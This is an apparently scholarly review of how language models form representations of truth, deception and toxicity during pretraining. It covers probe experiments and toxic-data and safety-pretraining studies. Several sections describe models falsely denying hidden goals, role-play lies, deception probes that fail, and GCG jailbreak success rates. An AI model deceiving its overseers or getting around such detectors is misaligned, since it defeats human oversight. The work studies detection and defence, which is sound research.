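Memorising the facts reduces the loss roughly a hundred times as much as using the truth bit does. With 512 attributes, a model that has learned nothing has a loss of 9 bits on the second attribute. At ρ = 0.99, a model that has memorised the facts but does not use the truth bit has a loss of about 0.17 bits, a reduction of about 8.8 bits. A model also cannot detect that "capital of France, Tokyo" is wrong until it has learned the right answer. Both considerations suggest that a model should memorise the facts before it learns to use the truth bit.

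### How the toy model separates true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer memorised facts before it linearly separated true examples from false ones. They trained it with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first was wrong. A linear probe could not separate true examples from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, when separation appeared abruptly. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute when the first attribute was wrong.

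A simplified version of the model, with fixed token vectors and attention spread evenly over earlier tokens, shows how the separation works. After training, each subject adds its memorised attribute's vector to the residual stream and subtracts its own. Each attribute likewise adds its subject's vector and subtracts its own. For "France, Paris", the contributions are Paris − France + France − Paris, which cancel. For "France, Tokyo", they are Paris − France + Japan − Tokyo, which do not cancel, so a false pair leaves a longer activation vector than a true one.

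A linear probe cannot detect this difference directly. The activation is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute, so the activations for "France, Paris" and "Japan, Tokyo" add up to the same total as those for "France, Tokyo" and "Japan, Paris". Any linear score therefore has the same average over the true pairs as over the false ones, so no threshold can separate them.

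*Layer normalisation*, a standard step that rescales each activation to a fixed length, solves this problem. As an illustration with invented sizes, suppose every activation contains one unit that identifies the current token and one that marks its position. A true pair adds nothing else, so the activation's length is √2, or about 1.41. A false pair adds four leftover units, so the length is √6, or about 2.45. Dividing by the length turns the position unit into 0.71 for the true pair and 0.41 for the false one, so a cut-off of 0.56 now separates them. Normalisation also makes the next prediction sharper after a true pair, because dividing by a smaller number leaves the memorised attribute with a higher score. In the fully trained model too, a probe succeeded only on activations taken after normalisation.

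### What happens if all the text is true?

The model still learned to separate true from false when ρ was 0.999, although it took longer. At ρ = 1, the training data contains no false examples. With fixed attention, the model still separated true from false pairs, because memorisation alone produced the cancelling contributions. With trainable attention, it did not, because it learned to attend only to the current subject. An earlier pair that is always true only adds noise to the next prediction.

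Taken literally, the toy result means that a perfectly accurate corpus could give a model no training incentive to represent truth, but that one false example in a thousand would be enough to create one. Filtering is unlikely to make web text that accurate, so if the result carries over, filtering for accuracy seems more likely to delay a truth direction than to prevent it.

### Tests on language models

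Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers, with two to nine layers, on pairs of plain English assertions about facts such as where a person works. The assertions in each pair were either both true or both false. The models again memorised first and separated true from false later, and by the end of training the last layer separated them almost perfectly. This is direct evidence that a corpus with clustered falsehoods can produce a truth direction. The experiment does not show that the clustering is necessary, because it had no comparison corpus with the same number of falsehoods scattered independently.

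They also tested Llama 3 8B, which had already been through ordinary pretraining. The probability it gave to the correct ending of the next sentence was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but a model that simply continued a pattern of wrong answers would behave the same way. The steering test is more informative. When they added three times the difference between the average "true" and "false" activations at one layer, the probability of the correct ending tended to rise, even after false sentences. The truth direction therefore affects the model's output, as well as being readable from its activations.

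Checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B show when the direction forms during training. The probe's task was to classify the sentences before a statement as true or false. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training step | Statements completed correctly | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
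| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two measures rise together for much of training, rather than in distinct phases as in the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because a real model's training data keeps introducing new facts. In Pythia, the separation between true and false statements builds up gradually over many layers, and they found no sign that layer normalisation creates it. They present the toy mechanism as one possible way for a truth direction to form, and the Pythia results suggest that in large models it forms through a different mechanism, or several.

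Probes distinguish true statements from false ones more accurately in larger models. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as whether a man served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. In the Qwen2.5 family, the probes' error (1 − AUC) fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. This may be partly because larger models know more of the facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the truth direction also largely survives post-training (discussed in a later section).

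### Truth or consistency?

In the toy world, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. The prediction objective does not distinguish a fact from a falsehood that the corpus repeats consistently, and a controlled experiment suggests that this also matters outside the toy world.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another. Krestnikov then measured the probability each model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

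At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the consistent false rule. Models of up to 3 billion parameters also showed no preference for correct solutions over those that followed a consistent false rule. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. The exception was a different kind of single-rule error, for which the correct solution's share was 55.6%, so consistency does not fully explain the results.

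Krestnikov measured only the models' output probabilities, not their activations. Still, the result makes it likely that a truth direction learned from prediction tracks agreement with the regular patterns of the corpus. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the encoded notion of truth as consistency with most of the training examples. A model could then represent a misconception as true if thousands of pages repeat it in the same form. For data interventions, the number of false statements in a corpus therefore probably matters less than how well they agree with one another.

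### From falsehood to lying to deception

A probe for false statements would be of limited use against a dishonest model, because honest speakers also make mistakes and dishonest ones can mislead with the truth. Four invented remarks about Australia, whose capital is Canberra, show how the concepts come apart:

| Remark | False? | Speaker believes it false? | Intended to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
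| A tourist says by mistake that the capital is Sydney | Yes | No | No |
| An actor says it in a play | Yes | Yes | No |
| A quiz player says it to throw off a rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The player hints at it by saying that Sydney is the largest city | No | No | Yes |

A common definition in this research is that an AI lies if it states something it believes is false. Read strictly, this definition would make the actor a liar. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on *strategic deception*, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis covers only the first column of the table. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world has no speakers, so it has no beliefs or intentions for a model to represent.

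A language model's beliefs and intentions are hard to establish. Smith and colleagues borrow a comparison from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but only a poker player deceives strategically, bluffing because of what the opponent will conclude. A model that has learned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably more like the opossum.

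Role-play causes a second problem. In one test from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, though the model was probably not trying to fool anyone.

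A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, they found it very difficult to get the model to say otherwise. This suggests that its claim to be Qwen was closer to an honest mistake than to a lie. Researchers need to know which examples are deceptive to test whether a probe detects deception.

### What deception probes detect

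The standard method avoids some of this difficulty by using instructions as labels. Researchers present the same factual statement as the model's own response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They then train a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. They leave out the last few tokens so that the probe has to rely on the instruction's effect on the activations, not on whether the finished statement is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that earlier probes of this kind reached AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on tests of strategic deception not used in training.

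Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that this success does not extend to all kinds of deception. On ten datasets of responses from Gemma 2 9B, the standard probe averaged an AUC of 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on MASK questions about known facts. When they trained 2,000 probes with varied settings, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, and the choice of training facts explained 2.5%.

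Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses in nearly every setting, but a direction that works in one setting often fails in another. These failures could mean that models represent several kinds of deception separately, or that each probe relies on some incidental feature of its dataset.

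Good evidence supports the second explanation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses, some from models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed, especially when true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicated whether an answer was true.

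They then built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model has to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that tracks truth should score the first higher. Another test made false answers more likely than true ones, and the third gave the character a false private belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three after training on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with instructions. So these models do seem to have a readable representation of truth, but the earlier probes had tracked things that usually accompany it.

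*The Truth Was Never Gone* argues that a truth probe can score far below chance (0.5) even when the activations still distinguish true from false. If the correct answer is also the prescribed one in every training example, a probe trained to detect truth is equally trained to detect the prescribed answer. When the prompt later prescribes a lie, the two labels disagree, and a probe that tracks the prescribed answer gets the truth label wrong.

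Other results are more favourable. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained on other kinds of falsehood detected when a model falsely denied having a hidden goal. Their AUCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models built for the test. However, a measure based on the models' own reports did about equally well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for one of the best probes. The results are evidence that the activations contain this information, but probing them had little advantage over asking the models in this test.

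A probe with a high AUC can still miss most deception when false positives must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs when set to flag no more than 1% of neutral turns. *AgentDecept* also replayed Gemini's transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed the second model's activations. The probe therefore detected GLM-4.7-Flash's recognition of deception in Gemini's text, which is different from detecting a model's own intent to deceive.

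There may be no single deception direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) repeatedly removed the direction that best separated deceptive from honest arguments and looked for another. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions, depending on the model. Some of these may encode style or topic.

*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) looks for signs of knowledge in a model's activations, so it doesn't need a deception direction. It takes activations from a scripted denial, such as "I don't know", and compares questions the model can answer with questions nobody can. If the model denies knowing an answer while its activations resemble those for answerable questions, the denial is probably a lie. This tests what the model believes but not whether it intends to deceive.

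### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

None of these studies changed a pretraining corpus. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) suggests that models may have learned deceptive strategies from documents about a corporate fraud, which make up about 0.16% of the Pile, an open training corpus. It does not test this but presents it as a research opportunity. Pretraining experiments with text about AI, covered in a later section, measure deceptive choices in tests. No published study appears to have varied the amount of deceptive text in pretraining and measured how the model represents deception.

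*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) compared arguments that their writers believed with arguments they did not, and treated belief separately from factual accuracy. Detectors that had done well on other datasets fell to near chance, and the usual linguistic signs of lying no longer correlated with deception. If lies and sincere statements look the same, telling them apart does little to improve a model's predictions. Novels, court reports and histories, however, often reveal that someone lied and why, so a model that tracks people's intentions can better predict what happens next in such text. Models may learn the concept of deception more from these accounts than from deceptive text itself.

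A decisive experiment would separate these possibilities. It could start from a corpus with most accounts of lying filtered out and add stories about invented people and places, so that no other text supplies the facts. Each version of the corpus would contain the same facts, the same number of false statements and the same amount of text:

- In the first version, characters say false things because they are mistaken.
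- In the second, they say the same things while acting or joking, and everyone knows it.
- In the third, they say them to mislead someone, and the story later reveals this.
- The fourth uses the same lies but never reveals them.

Researchers would train several models from scratch on each version, with different random seeds, and give them all the same post-training. They would then fit the same probes to every model and test them on examples where falsehood, belief and intent vary independently, as in the Australian table. The tests should also vary whether an answer follows instructions, given what von Klinski and colleagues found. Researchers would measure the probes' accuracy, how entangled the directions for falsehood and intent are, and what steering along each direction does.

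The probes would also have to work on the models' own lies, since recognising a fictional character's deception may involve different activations from lying. A useful precaution here is to keep only questions that the model answers correctly under neutral conditions, so that a wrong answer under pressure is unlikely to be a simple error. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) did this in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*.

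If only the third version produced a distinct direction for intent, that would be good evidence that explicit accounts of lying shape the representation. If the fourth version produced one equally well, the lies themselves would be enough to form it. If all four models gave similar results, the concept probably draws on text that the filter missed. This would be unsurprising, because trust, secrecy and betrayal appear in a great deal of writing, and the representation of the months' calendar order survived a much more precise deletion.

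The compute required may be one reason why nobody has done this. Boxo and colleagues' probes performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70–80% accuracy only above 7 billion, so the experiment might need many pretraining runs at that size. Testing the truth co-occurrence hypothesis would take much less compute. Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers already form a truth direction, and it would be enough to train them on two corpora with the same false statements, clustered in one and scattered in the other.

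## Adding toxic forum posts to pretraining

For toxicity, unlike deception, researchers have changed the pretraining corpus and then examined the resulting activations. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues trained a series of small models on clean web text mixed with posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. These models produced more toxic text than a model trained only on clean text, but less when both were given steering or DPO. They attribute this to a clearer and less entangled representation of toxicity, though their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the change in behaviour.

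### The cost of toxicity filters

Many developers filter toxic text out of their corpora. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this filtering in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, as part of a study that pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They scored documents with Perspective API, a classifier that rates how toxic a text is likely to be, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text and separately measured how much toxic text it generated.

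The most heavily filtered models generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. Models trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of the web corpus C4, identified it best on every dataset tested. The inverse filter also raised average question-answering scores by 1.7% relative to no filtering, while the strictest toxicity filter lowered them by 2.7%.

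The strictest filter also discarded 39% of the corpus, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this loss of data may explain the lower question-answering scores. Toxicity filters tend to remove good writing too. In a second corpus, the Pile, books contained more profanity and sexual content than average but also scored higher on a quality classifier. The study measured only behaviour, so it does not show whether filtering changed how the models represent toxicity.

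### Twelve features in four dimensions

Li and colleagues began with a toy model, a transformer with four layers and a residual stream only four numbers wide. Its training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, simple processes that step through the same four symbols, each by its own rule. Each chain produces four distinct sequences, and each of these 12 sequences counts as a feature. Probes give each feature i a direction vᵢ of length 1, and its entanglement is

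Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

A feature's entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature. The formula uses the absolute value of the cosine because two directions with a cosine of −1 lie on the same line, so steering along one also changes the other.

Twelve directions cannot avoid overlapping in four dimensions, and a result called the Welch bound limits how small the largest overlap can be. Take N unit vectors in M dimensions and add up the squares of all N² dot products, including those of each vector with itself. The total is always at least N²/M, which here is 144/4 = 36. The 12 products of a vector with itself contribute 1 each. The other 132 must therefore contribute at least 24, an average of about 0.18 each. The largest square cannot be smaller than the average, so the largest overlap is at least

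√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8 / (11 × 4)) = √0.182 ≈ 0.43

The 0.43 figure is a minimum for the largest entanglement, but Li and colleagues use it as a minimum for the average. Twelve directions in four dimensions can't get quite that low. The best arrangement, the four axes and the eight diagonals (½, ±½, ±½, ±½), gives every direction an entanglement of 0.5. The trained toy models were much less orderly, with entanglement around 0.8.

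To imitate a filtered concept, Li and colleagues made one chain rare and then gradually increased its share of the data, training ten models with different random seeds on each mixture. As the rare features gained data, their entanglement dropped sharply and approached the average for the other features. Unlike Merullo and colleagues' correlations between co-occurrence and linearity, this is causal evidence that frequency affects entanglement. But the models were tiny and trained on meaningless sequences, and the rare features never became less entangled than the common ones.

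Separating one feature from the others can increase the entanglement of those others. Three evenly spread directions in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to 20 degrees apart and the third is as far from both as possible, the third's entanglement falls to 0.17, but the entanglement of the other two rises to 0.94. Making the toxicity direction less entangled might similarly make other concepts more entangled.

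### Six mixtures of clean and toxic text

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. They kept the amount of clean text from C4 constant and raised the proportion of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, with different seeds. The corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, far less than the trillions that developers now use.

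Every model trained on the same amount of clean text, so a loss of clean text cannot explain the results. But the models with more toxic data also trained on more text in total. Li and colleagues partly checked for this by comparing checkpoints trained on equal numbers of tokens. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Accuracy rose from 31.2% without toxic data to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%, so the toxic posts had little effect on capability.

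The experiment has no comparison model trained on the same amount of harmless forum posts. 4chan posts differ from C4 text in slang, length and format as well as toxicity, and any of these differences could have contributed to the results.

### A small gain in probe accuracy

Each of OLMo-1B's 24 layers has 16 attention *heads*, which are units that work in parallel. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on every head's activations to separate toxic from benign statements in ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset about 13 demographic groups, with toxicity rated by humans. They compared the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 25% toxic data.

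Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the toxic-data model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The toxic-data model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy. This may matter more than the average, because the steering method Li and colleagues used changes only the most accurate heads.

The confidence interval seems to reflect variation among the heads, which are not independent experiments because they belong to the same model. Two pretraining runs per mixture give little information about how much the average would vary with a new seed. Li and colleagues also do not report probe accuracy for the 10% mixture, which gave the best results after steering.

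The small average gain also shows that the clean model, trained only on C4, could already separate toxic from benign statements almost as well as one that had also seen billions of tokens from 4chan. C4 still contains novels, news and arguments, and the result fits the earlier suggestion that many ordinary words carry information about hostility, as they do about the seasons.

Li and colleagues also examined which tokens lie closest to each model's toxicity direction. They trained new probes on the residual stream using online comments labelled for toxicity, took the direction from the most accurate layer, and listed the 50 tokens whose unembedding vectors were nearest to it. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the toxic-data model. Most tokens on both lists are word fragments or have no obvious connection to toxicity. The lists also include names of groups, such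 as "Gay" for the clean model and "Jews" for the toxic-data model, so the directions may partly track mentions of groups that toxic comments often target. The comparison is weak evidence because it rests on one list per model and a count made by inspection.

### Steering the models away from toxicity

Li and colleagues used *inference-time intervention* to steer the 30 most accurate heads at three strengths. They had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. They measured the damage to general ability by *cross-entropy loss*, the model's average prediction loss on ordinary web text.

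| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the toxic-data model's output was clearly more toxic than the clean model's. Under weak steering, its output was less toxic on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and the loss of both models rose by only 0.03. Even a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased output made the toxic-data model less toxic than the clean model. It scored 29.07 on ToxiGen and 24.84 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 32.12 and 31.00 for the clean model.

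The scores under strong steering are the least useful for comparing the models, even though they look the most impressive. A badly damaged model may score low on toxicity partly because its text makes less sense. Strong steering raised the toxic-data model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 46% for the toxic-data model and 24% for the clean model.

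A fairer comparison matches the models by loss. The toxic-data model under medium steering has a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. At these settings, the toxic-data model does much better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82, where lower is better) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).

The case for toxic data is stronger at settings that sacrifice less general ability. With weak steering, the toxic-data model is less toxic on ToxiGen than the clean model with medium steering (16.25 against 28.31) and about as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (20.09 against 20.41). Its loss is also lower (2.65 against 2.72). The added posts therefore seem to improve the trade-off between toxicity and general ability, but the size of the improvement depends on the test and on how much general ability a developer would give up.

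### Fine-tuning the same models

Li and colleagues also tested SFT and DPO, and SFT benefited little from toxic pretraining. After SFT, the model pretrained on the 10% mixture had toxicity scores of 37.62 on ToxiGen and 25.78 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 39.27 and 28.00 for the model pretrained on clean data. With so few pretraining runs, differences this small could be noise. But SFT did remove the toxic-data model's large initial disadvantage.

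The gain with DPO was much larger. On ToxiGen, toxicity after DPO was 38.86 with clean pretraining and 27.45 with the 10% mixture. On RealToxicityPrompts, the scores were 29.67 and 13.02. DPO barely reduced the clean model's toxicity. Loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.73, so damage to general ability cannot explain the improvement. The DPO result is perhaps the best evidence in the paper that toxic pretraining data can help, because it doesn't depend on the choice of steering strength.

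Li and colleagues did not fine-tune their detoxified models again, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last. DPO tends to bypass the mechanisms that produce toxic text rather than remove them, as a later section explains, and toxic pretraining may make those mechanisms stronger. A model that needs DPO to suppress them might then regain more toxicity after benign fine-tuning.

They tested the steered models against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. Chance could explain the difference between the two steered models, which is 15 of the 200 requests, and strong steering had also done more general damage to the 10% model.

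### Why might 10% be the best share?

Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan posts rose to 10%. Above that share, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's level. After SFT and DPO, toxicity was lowest at 10% or 15%. Li and colleagues do not explain why toxicity is lowest at an intermediate share, and they advise developers to find the best share by experiment.

One plausible explanation is that toxic data has two effects that grow at different rates. More toxic posts make the model more likely to write toxic text, and toxicity without steering kept rising until toxic data reached a 20% share. The benefit for steering may level off sooner, since the rare features in the toy model stopped improving once they were about as well separated as the common ones. Beyond that point, more toxic data would make the model more toxic without making its toxicity easier to correct.

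If the explanation above is right, probe accuracy or some other measure of the toxicity direction should level off near 10%. Li and colleagues report probes only for the 0% and 25% mixtures, so their probe results can't confirm this. When they asked the models directly whether statements were toxic, accuracy kept improving as the toxic share rose, which is some evidence against an early plateau. The position of the minimum is also uncertain, because the mixtures are 5 percentage points apart and each has only two seeds. A larger model trained on trillions of tokens would see far more toxic posts at the same percentage, so its best share could be much lower.

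### Is lower entanglement the reason?

Li and colleagues argue that more toxic data makes the toxicity direction less entangled, which makes it easier to steer and so leads to less toxic output. They measured entanglement only in the toy model. For OLMo-1B, they measured probe accuracy, which can be high even if the toxicity direction overlaps heavily with anger or slang. They conclude that their language models developed less entangled features for toxicity, but they report no cosine similarities between toxicity and other concepts in those models.

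The losses in the steering experiment do not fit the explanation very well either. If toxicity overlapped less with other concepts, subtracting it should do less damage to general ability. At the same nominal strength, steering did as much damage to the toxic-data model as to the clean one, or more:

| Steering strength | Rise in loss, clean model | Rise in loss, 10% toxic model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.03 | 0.03 |
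| Medium | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Strong | 0.28 | 0.61 |

This does not rule out lower entanglement, since the same nominal strength may produce a larger shift in one model than in the other. But the clearest improvement was in how much toxicity fell for a given loss. That could be because the direction has more influence on toxic output, even if it overlaps with other concepts as much as before.

A concept's influence on a model's output can be measured. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used a measure of how well a concept lines up with the output. This measure predicted the strongest effect of steering across 24 families of concepts in five models, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. Applying it to models trained on all six OLMo mixtures, and computing the cosines between toxicity and a range of other concepts, would help distinguish the two explanations. Also testing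 a model trained on harmless forum posts would show whether toxicity is what matters.

### What later studies found

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with raw toxic posts at a larger scale. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide the closest support in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe they compared. The others had also trained on harmful web text that the researchers had rewritten with explanations of the danger or turned into refusals. In some runs, they also tagged harmful text, a method the next section covers. Introducing this material earlier made safe and harmful text easier for a linear probe to separate, especially with the tags.

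These results are consistent with Li and colleagues' conclusion that removing all harmful material can leave a base model less safe. They do not show that raw toxic posts help, because the models also learned how to respond from the added text. The same limitation applies to *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026). In that study, models' tendency to refuse harmful requests fell by 24.0 percentage points during DPO if pretraining had ended with harmful drafts and critiques of them, and by 32.2 points if it had ended with ordinary web text.

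Other work favours keeping toxic text out. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), removing the toxic sentences from a small corpus, 3.39% of the total, reduced bias and slightly lowered performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences, a kind of control that Li and colleagues' experiment lacks, lowered performance equally but reduced bias less. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) identifies the tokens that contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than in models trained without the method, and up to three times less than with alternatives such as DPO.

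Neither study directly contradicts the main finding, since Li and colleagues also found that toxic data makes an untreated model worse. The evidence lacks a comparison, at equal loss and on the same test prompts, between a model trained with *IF-GUIDE* and one trained on toxic data and then treated with DPO.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) addressed a similar worry by testing whether a model that has never learned about a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. They filtered medical text out of pretraining as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Linear probes could still separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as in an unfiltered model, and the difference in accuracy shrank as the models grew. After training to refuse medical questions, models pretrained without the medical tokens refused them about twice as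 often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. A model pretrained with whole documents removed instead refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford argue that this does not conflict with the findings on toxicity. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a filtered model can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words. Toxic remarks mostly consist of words that also appear in harmless text, so recognising them depends on how the words are combined. Filtered models had trouble telling two medical specialties apart, which supports the argument because the vocabulary of both was unfamiliar. If the argument is right, the case for keeping bad data applies mainly to concepts such as toxicity that lack a distinctive vocabulary, and gives little reason to keep instructions for making weapons.

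The review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering entire scientific domains out of training data can build durable safeguards, while filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text. The first review cites Li and colleagues for its conclusion about toxicity, so it adds no independent evidence that their result would hold in a larger model.

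## Rewriting and tagging harmful web text

Developers can rewrite or annotate harmful text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used both methods to pretrain a model called SafeLM. Sam and colleagues later ran linear probes on models pretrained with the same methods. Annotation made it much easier for the probes to separate harmful text from safe text, but the models with the cleanest separation usually did not write the safest text.

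### Labels that steer a model

Label-conditioned pretraining attaches labels to pieces of training text so that the model learns how text with one label differs from text with another. The user can then supply the label for the kind of text they want the model to generate. Two 2023 papers applied this idea to safety.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored every sentence of a corpus for toxicity, put a special "good" or "bad" token in front of it, and trained small models (124 million parameters) on the result. When they began generation with the "good" token, the output's average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. They also tried introducing feedback only after ordinary pretraining on 50% or 90% of the data, and none of these models matched those trained with feedback from the start. But they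 also saw less labelled text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

Korbak and colleagues tested their models' representations indirectly, by fine-tuning the models on language-understanding tasks, and did not examine activations. The models trained with labels did nearly as well as ordinary ones, so the labels seem to have done little harm.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) labelled pretraining text in plain English, with phrases such as "This is a non-toxic post". The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt would be toxic fell by about 61%, but most of the benefit depended on including the label in the prompt. Even without it, the models were slightly better at recognising offensive text from a few examples (AUC rose by 1.3%), so the labels may have helped them recognise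 such text as well as avoid producing it.

Developers also use labels for purposes unrelated to safety. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes putting labels for content type, language, domain and source before each pretraining example.

### One post, five treatments

Suppose a forum post reads: "Neighbour keeps taking your parking spot? Let the air out of his tyres at night. He'll blame the cold." Maini and colleagues' recipe has five parts, and this is roughly what each would do with the post:

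| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Scoring | 3 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), with the reason "illegal activity" |
| Rewriting | A teacher's script: "Some people take revenge by letting down a neighbour's tyres. It may look like a joke, but driving on a flat tyre can cause a crash." |
| Refusal | A dialogue in which one person asks how to let down the tyres unnoticed, and the other politely declines, explains the danger and suggests leaving a note |
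| Moral education | A short web article on why damaging someone's property is a bad way to settle a dispute |
| Harm tag | The original post with a special token at random positions: "Let the air TAG out of his tyres at night." |

The actual recipe treats each post according to its score. It rewrites text scored 1 to 3 and creates refusal dialogues from text scored 4 or 5. A language model then turns those dialogues into the moral education articles.

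Maini and colleagues scored each document with both a language model and a smaller classifier, and kept the higher score. This catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Automatic scorers can be badly wrong. One model they tried gave a score of 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, on the grounds of self-harm and radiation exposure, and they chose a different model.

Another language model rewrote the text in formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child. It was prompted to keep the original ideas, explain why they were sensitive and make each sentence safe on its own. The rewritten corpus came to about 100 billion tokens.

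The tag takes up about 5% of positions in harmful text and never appears in safe text. Its main use comes at generation, through a method called SafeBeam. The model keeps several candidate continuations, and at each step SafeBeam discards the half after which the tag is most likely to come next. It then keeps the most probable of the rest. With invented numbers, the candidates after "He took my parking spot again, so I" might be:

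| Candidate | Probability | Probability that the tag comes next |
|---|---|---|
| let his tyres down | 0.30 | 0.040 |
| scratched his car | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| left him a note | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| called the landlord | 0.10 | 0.002 |

Ordinary decoding would choose the tyres most often. SafeBeam discards the first two candidates and prefers the note.
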